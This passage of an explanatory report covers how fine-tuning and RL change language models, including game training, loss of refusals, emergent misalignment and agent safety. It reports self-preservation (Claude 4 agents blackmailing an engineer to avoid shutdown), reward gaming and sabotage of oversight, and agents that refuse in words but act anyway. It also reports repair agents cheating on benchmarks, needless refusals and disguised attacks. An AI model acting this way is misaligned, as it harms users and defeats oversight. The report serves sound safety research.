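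RL also helped in noughts and crosses, where each move changes the board. Against a random opponent, the small model's average score rose from 0.15 to 0.75, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0. Against a strong search program, it went from losing almost every game to drawing on average. These were small models from 2024, so current models may explore better without special training.

### Training on moral rewards

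Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, tested objectives that conflict with an agent's own gain. They trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. The table lists the agent's points first, then the opponent's.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
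| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In any single round, defecting earns the agent one point more whatever the opponent does, but two defectors do worse than two cooperators. The researchers compared several rewards:

- **Selfish:** the agent's own points.
- **Deontological:** −3 for defecting against an opponent who cooperated on the previous move, and 0 otherwise. This expresses a duty not to betray a cooperator.
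- **Utilitarian:** both players' points added together.

An output that was not a legal move received a reward of −6. The moral rewards changed the agent's behaviour and could make an agent unlearn a selfish strategy from earlier training.

In a harder test, the agents played four other two-player games with different payoffs. Some of the learned strategies carried over, but the utilitarian agent failed to keep to its principle in a game where both players earn most by defecting together.

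This failure is easy to understand because cooperating in the training game raises the combined score by two points whatever the opponent does, from 4 to 6 if the opponent cooperates and from 2 to 4 if the opponent defects. An agent could therefore earn the highest utilitarian reward by learning to always cooperate, without comparing totals. Always cooperating differs from maximising the total only in games where cooperation lowers the total, so a developer who wants the agent to learn the general principle should include such games in training.

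*MoralReason* (2025) argues that even the successful transfers are weak evidence, because the test games were so similar to the training game and the training was so long. It also points out that the agent was rewarded only for its moves, not its reasoning. Both objections seem fair. The experiment shows that RL can instil a moral rule in a small set of games, but a contract negotiation would be a much harder test.

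SFT can also tune a model to a stated preference. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trained one version of GPT-4o to follow an economic model of rational self-interest and another to follow a model of moral preferences. The two versions behaved differently in three kinds of economic game. Their choices mostly fitted their stated beliefs about the other player, and the exceptions are a milder form of the gap that Schmied and colleagues found.

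### A small chess model

Chess is a single environment with a clear objective. *When Smaller Models Win* (Rosenblat, 2026) describes training a 15-million-parameter language model on chess using a Mac mini. The model correctly predicted a human player's next move 27 per cent of the time. A typical position has about thirty legal moves, so random guessing would be right about 3 per cent of the time.

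The 27 per cent figure measures imitation, including of mistakes, not playing strength. A developer could tune the model to win by following this training with RL on game results. Rosenblat trained the model from scratch, so the experiment is an example of specialised pre-training, not post-training.

The same O'Reilly article gives examples of small models tuned for agent work, including LiteResearcher, a four-billion-parameter model that beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some search benchmarks. Much stronger general models have appeared since Sonnet 4.5, but a small model can still be attractive if it runs on the developer's own hardware. Running it there also gives the developer control over the output. In chess, for example, the software can block illegal moves before the model chooses, so training does not have to teach the rules perfectly. Similarly, Schmied and colleagues' noughts-and-crosses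 agent played well only when the prompt listed the legal moves.

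## Effects on safety, in answers and in actions

Before release, developers train a general model to refuse requests for help with fraud, violence and other serious harm. A company that later specialises the model can weaken these refusals without meaning to, even if its data is harmless. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that training on common, harmless datasets made models less safe, though less so than training on harmful examples did. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) describes the same effect in Llama 2 and Mistral models trained on school maths, sentiment labels or code, and treats it as a kind of forgetting.

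### Why harmless examples weaken refusals

A typical fine-tuning dataset contains thousands of requests, each followed by an answer. If no example shows a refusal, every example makes the model more likely to begin by answering.

The opening words of a reply matter because the rest usually follows from them. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, found that whenever an eight-billion-parameter Llama model refused a harmful web task, it began with "I cannot". After they fine-tuned the model on ordinary web tasks, it became much more likely to open with words that begin carrying out a harmful task.

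A change in the first few words can therefore have a large effect. Suppose a model begins its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 90 per cent of the time, which is odds of nine to one. If fine-tuning divides those odds by 20, the model refuses only 31 per cent of the time, although its general knowledge may have hardly changed.

### Medical models and other public fine-tunes

*RefusalGuard* (2026) found that after training on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the model refused only 62 to 67 per cent of harmful requests, depending on the test. Training on general instructions instead gave nearly the same result, so the medical content was probably not the cause.

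Medical models also show safety losses when compared with their own starting models. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tests medical safety in three-turn Japanese conversations. Medical fine-tuning lowered the safety score of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 5.60 to 4.50, and that of a 32-billion-parameter one by more, from 6.40 to 4.85.

Specialised training does not always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several medical models with general ones as controllers for a robot that assists patients. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its general counterpart, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. Overall, medical training did not significantly improve safety.

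Specialisation can also make a model too cautious. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) tested public fine-tunes of Llama and Qwen models. The Qwen fine-tunes scored 20.1 points worse on average than their starting models at avoiding needless refusals, while the Llama fine-tunes scored about 2.6 points better. A hospital should therefore test whether a model still answers legitimate questions about dangerous drug doses, as well as whether it refuses harmful requests.

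### Thomson's value re-alignment

Thomson's developers deliberately changed the model's values before adding any legal knowledge. They wanted it to discuss politically sensitive subjects according to the Public AI Constitution, an openly developed set of principles, instead of the values from its original training. They first edited the weights to suppress the unwanted behaviour, then used DPO to train the model to prefer answers that followed the constitution.

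Chen and colleagues tested the result by asking the model about contested geopolitical topics and having five model judges grade its answers. The realignment score rose by about 75 points on a scale from 0 to 100. General capability stayed within a point of its starting value, and refusals of unsafe requests fell by 0.8 percentage points. Simpler weight edits had changed the model's values less and reduced refusals more.

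Results are much less favourable on a larger safety test of 11,167 cases, many of them reworded or disguised to get past a model's safeguards. The table shows the percentage of cases that the large model passed when it reasoned before answering.

| Type of case (number) | Starting model | After re-alignment | Final Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases (11,167) | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |
| Reliable information (2,700) | 94.7 | 65.2 | 89.8 |
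| Harmful content and misuse (4,190) | 93.4 | 74.8 | 91.2 |
| Political viewpoints (450) | 97.8 | 72.4 | 93.8 |
| Resisting manipulation of instructions (1,077) | 99.0 | 93.1 | 96.0 |
| Privacy and confidentiality (1,100) | 99.0 | 92.4 | 99.0 |
| Professional limits (1,200) | 99.8 | 93.2 | 98.9 |
| Avoiding needless refusals (450) | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.3 |

Chen and colleagues do not explain the 17-point drop after re-alignment. The larger test shows a similar drop, from 93.6 to 78.8 per cent, when the model answers without reasoning first. The 0.8-point figure was also measured without reasoning, so the difference in mode cannot account for the gap between it and the 17-point drop.

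The content of the tests is a better explanation. More than four-fifths of the extra failures came from two categories, reliable information and harmful content. A test of refusals would miss failures in the first, which covers invented facts, unverifiable claims and acceptance of a user's false assumptions. In the second, about 70 per cent of the cases are altered versions of a simpler request, so the re-aligned model may still have refused plainly worded harmful requests while failing on disguised ones.

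The training data may also have contributed. When the developers generated preferred answers for DPO, a judge model discarded any that refused, deflected or stayed vague. This filter makes sense for political questions that the starting model tended to avoid, but it could also have taught the model to answer when it should have declined or corrected the user. The small Thomson model's score fell only 1.5 points at this stage, from 89.2 to 87.7, so re-alignment does not always lower the score as much.

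Later training recovered most of the loss. The first RL stage included rewards for safe responses, resistance to adversarial instructions and agreement with the constitution, but no experiment isolates their effect. The developers also generated some of the RL questions with the same software as the safety test, although the questions were different.

The final model still failed about 740 cases, compared with about 450 for the starting model. A model judge graded the answers without a check against human judgement, and the test did not include attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Chen and colleagues also present the re-aligned model as usable without the later stages. A firm that used that model and checked only its refusal score would have missed a serious decline in safety.

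### Emergent misalignment

Losing refusals makes a model more willing to help with harmful requests. In *emergent misalignment*, narrow training leads a model to give harmful answers to harmless questions on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world, even when the question had nothing to do with programming.

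A comparison model trained on secure code did not behave this way, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the often-quoted misalignment rate of 20 per cent comes from eight questions that Betley's team selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

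Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tested whether bad professional advice has the same effect (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). For each of eight fields, including health, law and personal finance, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer caused broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

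Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice, which is worrying for developers of specialised models because subtle errors are harder to find. However, these answers were deliberately wrong, whereas errors in a real legal dataset would usually be scattered among correct answers. Wang and colleagues found that the effect depended on the proportion of wrong answers. In tests with human-written text, broad misalignment appeared only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

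RL can produce the effect too. Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and the model became broadly misaligned. Reward gaming on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not cause broad misalignment.

### Why a narrow lesson might spread

One explanation is that the model learned during pre-training to write as many characters, including villains, and that further training on bad examples makes it more likely to write as a villain. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features people can try to interpret. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was more active in the misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

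*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Strengthening one feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, which is better evidence that the features affect behaviour than a correlation alone would be. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

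Other researchers think that the model picks up on the intent implied by its examples, such as an assistant hiding flaws from a user, or that the training process is the cause. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, note that the explanations rest on different models, datasets and training methods, so they are hard to test against one another. The explanations may also be compatible, since an implied bad intention could make the model more likely to adopt the villain's voice.

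### How common and how lasting the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, training each open model twice. They counted a model as misaligned only if it did significantly worse than a version trained on secure code. GPT-4o showed the effect, but only two of the open models did in both runs. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, so developers who test small models may be falsely reassured about large ones.

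The affected models usually became misaligned after they had learned most of the task. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the coding task after eight of its 40 updates and became misaligned only later. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training before misalignment appeared would have kept at least 90 per cent of the task performance. With GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3 per cent of its original value removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the task performance.

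Early stopping is an easy precaution, but it may not suit every specialised model. In Doll and colleagues' experiments, the factual accuracy of medical models kept improving until the end of training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found none that clearly improved alignment at a similar or lower training loss. Slower training may therefore help mainly when the model also learns its examples less thoroughly.

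Researchers disagree about how easily the effect can be reversed. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traces a similarly quick recovery largely to differences in the length of training answers. When the answers were similar in length, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

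After a remedy, a model can also look safe on standard questions but still misbehave in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that this could happen with each of three remedies: mixing in harmless data, fine-tuning on good behaviour afterwards, and inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts ask for the bad behaviour so that the model associates it with those prompts. The researchers found these contexts hard to predict, so a developer cannot simply test for all of them.

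Better measurement may settle some of these disputes. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark with 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. The benchmark leaves out items from the field the model trained on and measures refusals and general capability separately. Across eight models and 13 training datasets, models with almost the same overall misalignment rate often misbehaved in different ways. Comparison models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no effect.

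### When refusals do not carry over to actions

A model that refuses a request in conversation may still carry it out when it has tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tested models on identical prompts with and without tools. The models committed no violations without tools, but the violation rate reached 85 per cent with them. Sometimes a model wrote a refusal and made the forbidden tool call anyway.

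Training a model to act can widen this gap. Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned five models on harmless web or coding tasks, then gave them ordinary and harmful tasks. Each cell in the table shows the percentage before and after fine-tuning.

| Agent | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web: Llama 3.1 8B | 2 → 22 | 24 → 62 | 32 → 8 |
| Web: GLM-4 9B | 5 → 17 | 27 → 54 | 3 → 5 |
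| Web: Qwen2.5 7B | 3 → 7 | 14 → 57 | 3 → 13 |
| Code: Llama 3.1 8B | 72 → 72 | 43 → 66 | 15 → 3 |
| Code: GLM-4 9B | 23 → 73 | 63 → 72 | 14 → 1 |
| Code: Qwen2.5 7B | 70 → 85 | 58 → 86 | 6 → 3 |
| Code: GPT-4o-mini | 41 → 70 | 30 → 42 | 40 → 37 |
| Code: Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51 → 84 | 50 → 78 | 20 → 3 |

Every agent completed more harmful tasks after training, but a drop in refusals explains only part of the increase. The Qwen web agent refused more often after training and still completed four times as many harmful tasks, probably because it had become better at using websites. The untrained agents had refused few harmful tasks, and they seemed safer partly because they failed at tasks they attempted. Developers should therefore measure refusals and completed harmful tasks separately.

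*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that four models with ordinary safety training scored poorly on safety when they acted as agents. They were tested on 144 tasks with simulated tools, where the danger came from careless handling of legitimate requests. The researchers then trained the models to use tools safely, and afterwards to be more helpful. The models kept 84 per cent of their safety gains, which suggests that safety training for actions can survive later training.

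### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Anthropic found a similar gap in its own models. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models working as agents sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to safety training that had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools.

Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22 per cent of tests involving blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well lowered this only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the training examples also explained the ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

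Three million tokens of a different kind of data worked at least as well as about 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios, which had brought the rate down to about 1 per cent. In these examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice but never has to act. The result depended on the quality of the advice. Without a final step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution for its models, the rate was 19 per cent.

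Safety training in conversation can therefore carry over to actions, but whether it does depends on what the conversations teach. The earlier conversations mostly taught the model how to respond to a user's harmful request, while the advice examples taught it how to weigh a goal against the rules. This difference may matter especially to a developer whose agent will meet situations the training data does not cover.

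Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems, which reduced its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. They also tried adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations. This made the model's behaviour as an agent improve slightly faster, although it never needed the tools. The benefits of the documents and of good conversation data lasted through later RL.

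Training directly on scenarios that resemble a test can make the test misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. In later work, Anthropic still found concerning behaviour when it explored a wider range of simulated deployments. All these experiments used Anthropic's own models and general safety training, so they do not show how well the gains would last if a customer fine-tuned the model for legal or medical work.

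### Protecting safety during specialisation

The most direct protection is to restrict changes to the internal representations associated with refusing, as *RefusalGuard* does. After MedQA training, the protected model refused about 95 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 62 to 67 per cent after ordinary LoRA training. Ordinary training gave slightly better medical scores, but that would rarely justify losing about a third of the refusals.

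Hahm and colleagues changed the start of the agent's replies without changing its weights. When a Llama agent had to begin every reply with "I can't", it refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success rate on ordinary ones fell from 22.4 to 10.3 per cent. They then had a language model propose many other openings and kept the one that best balanced safety and usefulness. On average, this raised refusals by 68.3 percentage points for web tasks and 44.6 for coding, while ordinary performance fell by 1.8 points. A developer can add this protection after training, but only if they can set the start of each reply.

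Removing bad examples from the training data is sensible but may not be enough. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) used synthetic agent data from a model prompted to include harmful actions. The researchers filtered those actions out, but an agent trained on the remaining data still became misaligned. Something in the choice or order of the harmless actions may have passed on the harmful tendency, though the experiment could not show what it was.

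In the same study, all the fine-tuned models, including those trained on harmless data, declined by similar amounts on four standard question-based tests of safety and truthfulness, but their behaviour as agents differed clearly. Developers therefore need to test actions directly, because they could not have told from answers alone which agent was dangerous. These tests are most useful after every training stage, since Thomson's final score alone would not have shown the large drop after re-alignment.

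### Automated repair

AI agents can now search for ways to fix a safety problem once a developer has measured it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten problems to fix in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, inventing facts and following instructions hidden in documents. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single GPU and shared the results.

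The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following. The best method for each problem also improved a benchmark the agents had not seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so a developer who wants a lasting fix should measure the problem in several ways.

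The methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven problems for which people had submitted ideas. This comparison favours the agents, because their score was the best of about 150 attempts. Each person had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing results. The agents cheated in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 recorded runs, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. These runs were detected and excluded.

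A hospital could use similar agents to restore refusals after medical training, although the experiment did not include specialised models. The hospital would first need reliable tests of the behaviour it wanted to restore. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when people cannot easily check automated research, it may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers wrongly confident that a model is safe.
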